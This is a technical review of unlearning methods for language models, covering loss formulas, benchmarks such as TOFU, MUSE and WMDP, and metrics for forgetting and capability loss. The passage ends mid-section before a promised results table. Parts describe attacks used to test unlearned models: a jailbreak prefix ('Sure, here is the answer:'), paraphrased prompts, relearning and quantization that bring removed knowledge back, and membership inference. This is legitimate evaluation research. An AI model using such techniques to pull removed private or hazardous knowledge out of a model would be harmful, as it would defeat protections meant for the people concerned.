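# Comparing Unlearning Methods for Language Models: Forgetting, Capability Cost and Robustness

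## The methods and tests being compared

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, or the knowledge the model learned from it, no longer affects its behavior, while its other abilities are preserved. The usual targets are private details about people, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Training a new model without the chosen data would remove its influence, but in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) judge this generally infeasible for large language models because the training data is vast and outside auditors cannot access it. Their survey covers more than 180 papers, most of them on more practical alternatives.

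The less compute-intensive methods were developed separately, which makes them hard to compare. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for methods and tests, point out that RMU, one of the best-known methods, first appeared on a single benchmark, and that two other benchmarks contained different versions of another method, NPO. The methods do share a goal. Each starts from the original model, which still holds the unwanted material, and should erase the influence of the forget set (the data to be removed) without changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers check for changes elsewhere partly on a separate retain set.

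Nearly all the methods fit one formula. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses the unwanted material. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises when the model gets worse on what it should keep, and the number $\lambda \geq 0$ fixes how much weight that damage carries. The retain loss is often just ordinary training on the retain set. A common alternative is a penalty on any drift between the new model's word probabilities and the original model's. Most of the inventiveness has gone into the forget loss.

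### The methods

Likelihood-reducing methods make the forget-set text less probable. The simplest is GradAscent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss $L$, the average negative log-probability of each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). GradAscent adjusts them to raise $L$ on the forget set $D_f$. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, training keeps reducing it long after the text has become improbable, and the damage can spread until the model no longer produces usable language. To limit this damage, GradDiff minimizes $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set $D_r$.

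*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a "simple drop-in fix" for gradient ascent. It borrows from direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget-set answers there. Its loss can be written as

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

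where $r$ compares the probability of the answer $y$ under the current model with its probability under the original one. Since $r$ cannot fall below zero, neither can the loss, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound for the steadier training. Differentiating shows the mechanism. The gradient is GradAscent's multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a factor that equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so examples that the model has already lost stop pulling on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the factor stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent, a limit that *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also notes. That paper sets $\beta$ to 0.9. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, set it to 0.1. Both cite the original NPO paper for their choice,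 so two table rows labelled "NPO" may describe rather different training runs.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. The braking now depends on how improbable the answer has become per token, whatever its probability was at the outset.

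Representation-based methods work inside the network. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) takes the activations $M_\theta(x)$, the numbers that an intermediate layer computes while the model reads a forget-set text $x$, and drives them towards a meaningless target:

$$\ell_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. The forget loss does not depend on the model's output. A retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. Training changes only three neighbouring layers, which saves memory. The approach comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). An earlier form, CUT, had a less arbitrary target. It shifted the activations along the difference between those for a prompt that describes the model as a novice in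 some field and those for a prompt that describes it as an expert.

Refusal-based methods specify what the model should say instead of the forgotten answer. IdkNLL uses ordinary training to teach the model to answer forget-set questions with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants, while also training it on the correct answers in the retain set. IdkDPO turns the same material into preference pairs, with the refusal preferred and the true answer rejected. The model may learn to decline everything, however. IDK+AP tries to prevent this with an "answer preservation" term, which makes the normal answer the preferred response on retain-set questions.

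UNDIAL and AltPO fall between these families because each trains the model toward a replacement other than noise or a refusal. UNDIAL takes the original model's probabilities for the next token, lowers the score of the token that appears in the forget set, and trains the model to match the adjusted distribution. AltPO uses the original model to generate plausible alternative answers to the forget-set questions, then trains it to prefer these over the true ones, so it would give fluent but false answers.

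The comparisons use two other methods as baselines. The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. *Who's Harry Potter* performs a similar subtraction on the model's output probabilities. Variants such as NPO+SAM and RMU+LAT add training steps to NPO and RMU that are meant to stop the knowledge from coming back.

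Method names are not consistent across papers. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses "DPO" for a method whose preferred response is a fabricated description of the person to be forgotten, whereas in most other comparisons the preferred response is a refusal. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses "Preference Optimization" for what later work calls IdkNLL.

### How the tests are built

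In the TOFU and MUSE tests, experimenters teach a model the material before trying to remove it. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. They fixed birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance because, in a trial version, GPT-4 kept giving its authors similar lives and books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors (train it further on this small data set), then use the unlearning method to try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The remaining authors form the retain set.

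MUSE applies the same scheme to real prose. Its news corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which Lee and colleagues split at random into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set excluded from all training. In the books corpus, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it, so a method has to remove the novels while preserving much of the knowledge about them. For each corpus, the team chose a base model that had not already been trained on the text.

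WMDP and RWKU test the removal of knowledge that the model learned in its original training. WMDP consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 4,157 of them in one version of the paper and 3,668 in the count that Qiu and colleagues give. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would defeat the purpose. The forget set is a collection of biomedical papers and GitHub documents on the same topics. The questions are not used in training, because the aim is to remove a whole field of knowledge rather than a list of answers. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the loss of general ability. Their retain set is Wikitext, which is encyclopaedia text. *Disentangling Forgetting from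 Utility* (2026) still uses the same kind of forget corpora together with Wikitext.

RWKU tests the removal of knowledge about 200 famous people, one at a time or in batches, and supplies neither a forget set nor a retain set. Jin and colleagues instead have the original model generate text about each person and train on that text. They score the result on 13,131 probes, more than half of which are adversarial, using methods such as role play, leading hints and asking the same question in another language. A further 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The team kept only the probes about a target that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Other models may answer fewer of them correctly even before unlearning,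 and Phi-3 Mini starts at 47.4 on the direct questions, against 76.4 for Llama 3.

Researchers disagree about which of the two designs is better. Maini and colleagues argue that most people who ask for erasure will be obscure, appearing in only a handful of documents, and that it is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean. Jin and colleagues object that a ready-made forget set is unrealistic, because what a model knows about someone comes from many scattered texts, and that feeding private text to the model again creates a second chance for that text to leak. Fan and colleagues add that the preliminary fine-tuning lowers a model's general ability before unlearning begins, which makes it harder to measure how much ability unlearning itself removes. These objections are fair, but when a fact's only source is a file that the experimenters wrote or selected, they can also train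 a model without that file. Nobody can do that at reasonable expense for knowledge spread across an entire pre-training corpus.

### The retrained model, and why zero is the wrong target

In TOFU and MUSE, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model behaves like this retrained model, which starts from the same base model and receives the same fine-tuning, minus the forget set. The term "retrained" is slightly too strong, since nobody repeats the original pre-training.

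A retrained model does not score zero on questions about the forget set. Many tests grade an answer by its word overlap with the correct one, and wrong answers can share words with it too. One TOFU answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model with no training data about her that picks up the phrasing but guesses "Romance" reproduces eight of the ten words in order and gets 0.8 out of 1 on a recall measure. Before training on any TOFU data, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 on this kind of measure. On the MUSE news articles, the retrained model scores 33.1 out of 100 on questions about the forget set, against 63.9 for the original model. When continuing the articles, it scores 20.8, against the original model's 58.4. For the Harry Potter books, the retrained model still gets 28.9 on the questions, presumably in part because its retain set includes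 the fan wiki.

"Lower is better" therefore holds only down to the retrained model's level. A method that scores above that level has under-forgotten, and traces of the data remain. A method that scores well below it has over-forgotten, suppressing guesses and general knowledge that a model trained without the forget set would have had. Over-forgetting often comes with damage to knowledge that should have been kept, and this report uses the same word for that damage. Both under-forgetting and over-forgetting compromise privacy. Lee and colleagues explain this through membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer whether a text was in its training data. Unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model trained on it, and abnormally high loss suggests that someone has tried to remove it.

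WMDP and RWKU have no retrained model to use as a target. The target on WMDP is chance accuracy, which is 25% on four-option questions. A lower score is no better, because a model that consistently avoids the right answer must in some sense be able to identify it. The target on RWKU is no knowledge of the subject, which has no exact score. The purpose of unlearning also affects whether an obvious gap in the model's knowledge is acceptable. Such a gap would fail a privacy test, but someone worried about bioweapons has little reason to mind it, provided the model can still help a biology student.

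### What the comparisons measure

A comparison can measure four things, though few measure all four. The first two are forgetting, which is how much of the target knowledge the model has lost, and utility, which is how well it has kept its other abilities. Utility tests tend to include questions that vary in how closely they relate to the forget set. TOFU covers the remaining fictitious authors, then real authors, then facts about the world. WMDP comparisons usually rely on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

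Fluency, meaning whether the model still writes readable and varied text, needs a separate test. A multiple-choice test only checks which of the letters A to D the model scores highest, so a model can pass even if it no longer writes coherent sentences. Li and colleagues therefore added a test of multi-turn conversation, and Jin and colleagues measured the variety of word pairs and triples in the model's answers.

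Robustness is whether the forgetting lasts when someone tries to undo it through hostile prompts, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), or relearning (further training on some of the forgotten material). Relearning tests again need a retrained model for comparison, because any model will learn the forget set if trained on it. Dorna and colleagues therefore check whether an unlearned model picks the material up faster than one that never saw it.

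## How forgetting is measured

A forgetting metric turns a model's behaviour on the forget set into a number. Some metrics use the text the model produces, and others use the probabilities it gives to text the experimenters supply. The two kinds can give different results, because a model may stop producing an answer while still giving it a high probability.

### Probability and word overlap

The most direct measure is the probability of the correct answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, Maini and colleagues use $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without the root, long answers would look forgotten just because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and the root restores this to 0.9. Some comparisons instead report perplexity, which is the reciprocal of this measure.

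A drop in the probability of the correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the fact. The answer may still be more probable than any alternative, in which case the model will keep giving it. Fine-tuning also inflates the probability of one particular phrasing, so a method can suppress that phrasing while the model can still express the fact in other words. The target probability isn't fixed either, because two retrained models that differ only in their random seeds may assign different probabilities to the same answer.

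ROUGE-L scores the generated text by finding the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. TOFU reports recall, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. MUSE reports F1, which also penalizes extra words in the model's answer. To measure verbatim memorization (VerbMem), MUSE gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compares the model's continuation with the real one. To measure knowledge memorization (KnowMem), it scores the model's answers to questions about the passage.

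A word-overlap score depends on phrasing as much as content. The wrong answer about Carmen Montenegro's genre scored 0.8 because it copied the sentence pattern. A reply of just "Historical Fiction" would give away the whole fact but score 0.2. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, raise a similar concern about a long, differently worded reply that contains someone's email address. Gibberish also scores low. One unlearned Llama-2-7B in the TOFU experiments answered a question about an author's plans with a few words about a book series and then "running running running". *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports baselines with ROUGE scores well below the retrained model's on TOFU and attributes the gap to mostly nonsensical output.

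ROUGE scores also depend on the prompt. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that simple paraphrases of the prompts raised unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold. TOFU originally tested models on the same questions used for training, so Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased ones. Their "jailbreak ROUGE" adds the opening "Sure, here is the answer:" to the prompt before measuring overlap as usual.

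### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's truth ratio is meant to detect knowledge that the model no longer states. It compares the probability of a true answer with that of false answers in the same style:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A_{\text{pert}}|}\sum_{\hat a\in A_{\text{pert}}} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $A_{\text{pert}}$ is a set of five false versions that GPT-4 wrote. The ratio uses a paraphrase because training inflates the probability of the original sentence. Suppose a model gives "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" a per-token probability of 0.6, and gives versions with a wrong genre, such as Romance, an average of 0.3. The ratio is 0.5, and a value below 1 means the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.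 As the model forgets the fact, the ratio should rise towards the value found in a retrained model.

"Truth ratio" refers to more than one formula. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the true answer by the sum of the probabilities of the true and false answers, which gives 0.67 in this example and falls towards 0.5 with forgetting. They describe TOFU's version as the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, although the TOFU paper defines it as above. Readers comparing truth ratios across papers have to check whether higher or lower values are better.

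Forget quality, TOFU's headline measure, compares whole sets of truth ratios. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model. For each model they then take $F(r)$, the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \sup_r \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\right|$$

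Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without 20 of them, the p-value on those 20 authors was about $2\times10^{-19}$. When they compared two different models that had both trained on the same authors, the p-value on those authors was 0.90. They preferred this test to a t-test because two models can have the same average ratio but different distributions.

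A high p-value only means that the test detected no difference, and the test's power depends on the number of questions. TOFU's smallest forget set (the 1% task) has 40 questions and its largest (the 10% task) has 400. By the standard large-sample formula, a gap of $D = 0.2$ gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions and about $2\times10^{-7}$ with 400, so forget quality is not comparable between the two tasks. The test also pools the questions, so two models can match overall while differing on individual facts.

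General damage to a model can also produce high forget quality. A model that assigns similarly low probability to all sentences has truth ratios near 1, much like a model that never learned the facts. On the larger forget sets, Maini and colleagues found that the models with high forget quality had become unusable, so they plot forget quality against utility.

### Exact memorization and extraction strength

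Exact memorization asks how many tokens of the answer the model predicts correctly when it sees all the true tokens before each one:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_{v} P(v\mid x, y_{<k}) = y_k\right\}$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the true answer. Extraction strength asks how much of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest without error. With $k$ as the number of tokens supplied and $f$ as the model's most probable continuation,

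$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\min\left\{k : f(x, y_{\le k}) = y_{>k}\right\}$$

The sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten words. Treat each as one token.

- The original model recites the sentence from the question alone, so $k=0$ and the extraction strength is 1.
- A refusal-trained model declines when it sees only the question but completes the sentence after the word "Carmen". Here $k=1$ and the score is 0.9, so the refusal has hidden the fact without removing it.
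- A model that has lost the genre but kept the sentence pattern gets every word right except "Historical". It needs nine words before it can finish, and its score is 0.1.

The last model predicts nine of the ten words correctly, so its exact memorization is 0.9. Extraction strength depends on where the errors occur. The most probable continuation matches the true text until the model's first mistake, so the smallest workable $k$ is the position of the last mistake. Extraction strength is therefore the share of the answer after that mistake, and it can never exceed exact memorization.

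This makes the score sensitive to word order. If the sentence had been "Historical Fiction is the genre in which Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes", a model that missed only the first word would score 0.91, despite having the same gap in its knowledge. A mistake on the final token reduces the score to zero, even if every earlier token is correct.

The wording of the test answers can also change which method appears to forget more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, measured extraction strength on TOFU's original answers and on paraphrases of them, where a lower score means less of the answer can be extracted. They first blended each unlearned model with the original model to even out retention across methods. On the 1% task with Llama-2-7B, GradDiff scored lower than GradAscent on the original answers (0.03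 against 0.13) but higher on the paraphrases (0.19 against 0.02).

### Membership inference and PrivLeak

Membership inference gives each text a score rather than testing whether the model can answer questions. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text. MUSE uses Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a text the model trained on contains few very improbable ones. Experimenters then check how well the scores separate the forget set from hold-out texts that no model in the experiment trained on. They report this as an AUC, the chance that a random text from one group scores above a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the groups.

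The two groups may differ slightly for reasons unrelated to training, so Lee and colleagues measure the unlearned model against the retrained one:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

They report PrivLeak as a percentage and accept values between −5 and 5. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so PrivLeak can range from −100 to about 113. The original model, which has not unlearned the articles, scores −99.8. Large positive values mean over-forgetting. NPO with ordinary training on the retain set reaches 105.8, and *GROM* (2026) still reports values above 100 for NPO and GradDiff on the same articles. The sign depends on how the AUC is calculated. Xu and colleagues calculate it the other way round, so their over-forgetting model has an AUC of 0.022 and their under-forgetting model has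 0.818.

When Xu and colleagues merged those two models, the result had an almost ideal AUC of 0.501, but it output "6 6 6 6" both when asked for a forgotten person's email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Lee and colleagues' table has a similar case. Plain GradAscent on the news articles yields a model that scores zero on both memorization tests and on the retain set, yet its PrivLeak is 5.2, just outside the accepted range. If training ruins a model's handling of forget-set and hold-out texts alike, the attack has little basis for distinguishing them.

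A method can also score well on PrivLeak and still over-forget on another metric. *GROM*'s own method reaches a PrivLeak of −0.22 on the Harry Potter books but cuts verbatim memorization to 2.4, below the 14.3 of Lee and colleagues' retrained model.

The choice of hold-out texts also introduces error. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary widely between random samples of the data. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.46 on the publicly released OLMo 7B model, while the official ideal in their competition was 0.5. The problem is harder outside a benchmark, because a developer who receives a deletion request rarely has a matched hold-out set or a retrained model.

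### Multiple choice and free answers

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. It takes little compute, and guessing provides a known floor. But a method that disrupts the format, for example by making the model choose "A" every time, will also score roughly 25% on four-option questions, whatever the model knows. Small differences near the floor mean little, because a model guessing on 1,000 such questions will score between about 22% and 28% in 19 runs out of 20. Wang and colleagues left this kind of score out of their comparison because someone has to design the questions by hand for each task.

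An entailment score grades free-form answers by meaning rather than by shared words. A second model, trained to judge whether one passage logically implies another, compares the unlearned model's answer with the reference answer. The score is the share of answers that imply the reference. "Historical Fiction" and a full sentence with the same content should both count as correct, and a sentence about Romance should not. The judge's mistakes make the score less accurate, and they are more likely on technical text or partly right answers. A refusal or a string of sixes also counts as forgetting because neither implies the reference, so fluency needs a separate check.

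### Two metrics, two winners

Lee and colleagues' news results show how much the choice can matter. They ran NPO with each of the two common retain losses, ordinary training on the retain set and a penalty on drift from the original model. These are their scores for the two resulting models:

| | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, ordinary retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 |
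| NPO, drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 |

Which method does better depends on the target as well as the metric. If lower scores are better, ordinary retain training does much better than the drift penalty on verbatim text but worse on questions. A publisher worried about copied articles would choose ordinary retain training, and someone who wanted the facts gone would choose the drift penalty, though neither model has forgotten the facts very well. If the target is instead to match the retrained model, the drift penalty is closer on both metrics, because ordinary retain training's verbatim score is so far below the retrained model's.

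### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They first tested faithfulness, which is how well a metric separates models that learned the facts from models that did not. They trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the TOFU task that removes 20 authors. Thirty learned about those authors from the original questions and answers, from paraphrased answers, or from Wikipedia-style biographies. The other thirty never saw the true facts. Some of these were trained only on the remaining authors, some also on false answers about the 20, and some on biographies of real celebrities. Learning rate and training length varied within each group. A metric's faithfulness score is its AUC for separating the two groups. The false answers and celebrity biographies prevent a metric from succeeding by detecting familiar names or a familiar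 format.

Robustness concerns unlearned models. The team produced about 400 of them with eight methods. For each metric, they kept only those that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the metric classed as having forgotten. They then retrained these models on the forget set for one pass and compared the rise in the score with the rise in a retrained model given the same treatment:

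$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

If the unlearned model recovers twice as much, $R$ is 0.5. The reasoning is that such a model probably still held knowledge that the metric had failed to register. A second test stores the weights at 4-bit precision, which adds no information about the forgotten authors. Here the robustness score is the metric's value before quantization divided by its value after, capped at 1, so it drops when knowledge seems to reappear. (The paper's labels for before and after are the wrong way round for this purpose, but its description of the test makes the intention clear.)

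The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and combined robustness, which is itself the harmonic mean of the two robustness scores. The overall score therefore stays low if any component is low.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
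| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE with jailbreak prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
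| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength ranks first because it scores well in every column. The truth ratio is the most faithful metric, but many models that pass it recover the facts much faster than a retrained model learns them. Most membership-inference scores are almost as faithful, but they change sharply when the weights are stored at lower precision. Dorna and colleagues therefore advise against relying on these scores alone. They measured forgetting in their own ranking of methods with extraction strength, exact memorization, truth ratio and paraphrased probability.

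The lead of extraction strength and exact memorization is clearer than the ranking below them, where nine metrics score between 0.66 and 0.73. With 30 models on each side, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so faithfulness scores of 0.92 and 0.95 are hard to tell apart. Robustness scores are also hard to compare, because each metric is tested on a different set of models, those it classes as unlearned. A strict metric may therefore be tested on models that have forgotten more thoroughly.

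The evidence comes from one 1-billion-parameter model and one TOFU split, and Dorna and colleagues say it needs to be extended to other tasks and methods. They also tried to read the forgotten facts from an intermediate layer, but nearly every metric got a perfect score, so they dropped the test. Their 12 metrics do not include forget quality, PrivLeak, multiple-choice accuracy or entailment. Extraction strength does not detect over-forgetting, because a retrained model and a ruined one can both score near zero.

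Wang and colleagues had already recommended extraction strength after a different kind of test. They compared five metrics: perplexity, ROUGE-L, exact memorization, extraction strength, and the divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions. They applied four unlearning methods to Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B at all three TOFU sizes, then measured how the scores changed under jailbreak prompts, relearning, attempts to decode the internal layers, and random changes to 5% of the tokens in the reference text. They argued that a good metric's scores before and after a disturbance should correlate linearly, so that the models keep their order even if every score changes. Extraction strength was the most stable metric under relearning and decoding, the two disturbances with the greatest effect. ROUGE was the least stable under relearning, and perplexity on retained data showed a negative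 correlation under decoding.

A high correlation does not establish that a metric measures knowledge, because a score that tracked general damage to the model might produce an equally high one. Dorna and colleagues addressed this problem with their faithfulness test. They also replaced the correlation with a comparison against retrained models, excluded models too damaged to use, and treated jailbreak prompts as a metric instead of a disturbance. Wang and colleagues give relearning less weight than jailbreaks and decoding because further training changes what the model knows, whereas Dorna and colleagues correct for that change with the retrained model and make relearning half of the robustness score. Extraction strength ranks first under both designs, which is fair evidence in its favour for short factual answers. Both teams worked only with TOFU, so neither tested extraction strength's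 reliability on long documents or hazardous knowledge.

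## What standard utility scores miss

Ruining a model is an easy way to make it forget, so comparisons report a utility score beside the forgetting score. On TOFU this is usually the "model utility" that Maini and colleagues defined. They take three measures: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the model's preference for the correct answer over false ones. They apply each measure to three sets of questions. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, give the sizes as 400 questions on the retained authors, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting scores $s_1,\dots,s_9$:

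$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

A harmonic mean drops sharply when any one score is low. For eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.48, while the ordinary average is 0.81. Good answers about the fictitious authors therefore cannot make up for the loss of world facts. But all nine scores come from short factual questions, so they do not cover arithmetic, instruction following or longer writing. They also exclude the model's answers to forget-set questions.

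Many methods train on the retained authors during unlearning, which can also inflate utility scores. In Shkabrii and colleagues' runs, NPO and UNDIAL ended with higher utility than the original model because the utility test included the retain-set answers used in training. The team counted anything above the original model's level as 100%. Without such a cap, gains from this extra training could offset losses on other questions.

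MMLU, the usual utility test on WMDP, has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25%, so a fall from 60% to 46% removes two-fifths of the accuracy above chance. Averaging over subjects can hide much larger losses in individual subjects. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce Li and colleagues' results for RMU on the model Zephyr-7B. Overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, about what guessing would give, and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security. Both are among the subjects that the benchmark counts as knowledge to keep. If all 57 subjects count equally, the virology loss lowers the average by less than half a point. Reporting the subjects nearest the forget set separately would expose such losses without any new test.

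### Free generation

Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. They gave one question to two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one unlearned with NPO and the other with RMU. Under multiple-choice scoring, both versions chose D, which counted as successful forgetting because the original model had chosen a different option. When they had to write an answer instead, both produced nonsensical text that matched none of the options.

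The difference comes from how many tokens each procedure considers. A language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ a raw score, or logit, $z_v$. Multiple-choice scoring compares four of these logits, while generation (in its simplest form) takes the highest of them all:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{v\in\{A,B,C,D\}} z_v, \qquad \text{next token} = \arg\max_{v\in V} z_v$$

Multiple-choice scoring that compares only the logits of the answer letters can miss damage to a model's ability to generate text. Suppose the letters A to D have logits of 12, 9, 8 and 7, and the highest logit of any other token is 5, so the model writes "A". If unlearning lowers only the four letters' logits by 10, A is still the highest of the four and the score stays the same, but the model now begins its answer with another token. Fan and colleagues examined the logits of the answer options and concluded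 that NPO forgets by collapsing them, which damages text generation. If the collapse spreads to harmless questions, MMLU will not detect it as long as the right letter still has the highest logit of the four.

Nonsense in reply to a hazardous question does not prove that the damage has spread, however. To find out, Fan and colleagues added two tests that require written answers: IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They give full figures for Qwen2.5-14B:

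| | MMLU | MathQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Unlearning worked about equally well in the two models, with WMDP accuracies of 0.36 for NPO and 0.32 for RMU. MathQA and GSM8K both pose mathematical problems, but only MathQA supplies answer options. The NPO model nearly matches the RMU model on MathQA, yet it solves no problems on GSM8K, where it has to write the answer. It has probably lost more of its ability to write out a solution than of its mathematical knowledge, although the two tests also differ in difficulty.

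The contrast is less clear on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice utility of NPO and RMU as similar there too, but they report MMLU scores of 0.46 for NPO and 0.60 for RMU. MMLU alone would have revealed a problem with NPO, but understated the damage. The Qwen results also cover only one reported version of each method, and a gentler NPO run might have preserved some arithmetic ability.

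Free-answer tests also change the assessment of other methods. On MMLU, the refusal-based IdkDPO had no clear advantage over the likelihood-reducing methods, which Fan and colleagues think is why researchers saw no utility benefit in it. On IFEval and GSM8K, however, its performance stayed close to the original model's. TAR, a variant of RMU designed to resist later tampering, did markedly worse than plain RMU on these two tests, so the added resistance made its written answers worse. A comparison that uses MMLU could catch both effects by adding one test of instruction following and one of multi-step problem solving.

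### Fluency on forget-set prompts

Utility tests leave out forget-set questions, and most forgetting metrics give gibberish answers a good score. OpenUnlearning, the shared library from Dorna and colleagues, therefore includes a gibberish detector, which checks whether the answers are still readable. A model retrained without the forget set would give a fluent guess, so gibberish departs from that reference. It also reveals to anyone who asks about the topic that someone has tampered with what the model knows about it.

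The problem is common. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Besides GradDiff and NPO, they tested PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn, which trains the model towards a short refusal. They also tested JensUn++, their revision of JensUn, which uses a full sentence as the refusal. The table gives percentages for everything except answer quality. To score answer quality, a language model compared each model's replies to 100 general prompts with the original model's replies, and higher scores are better.

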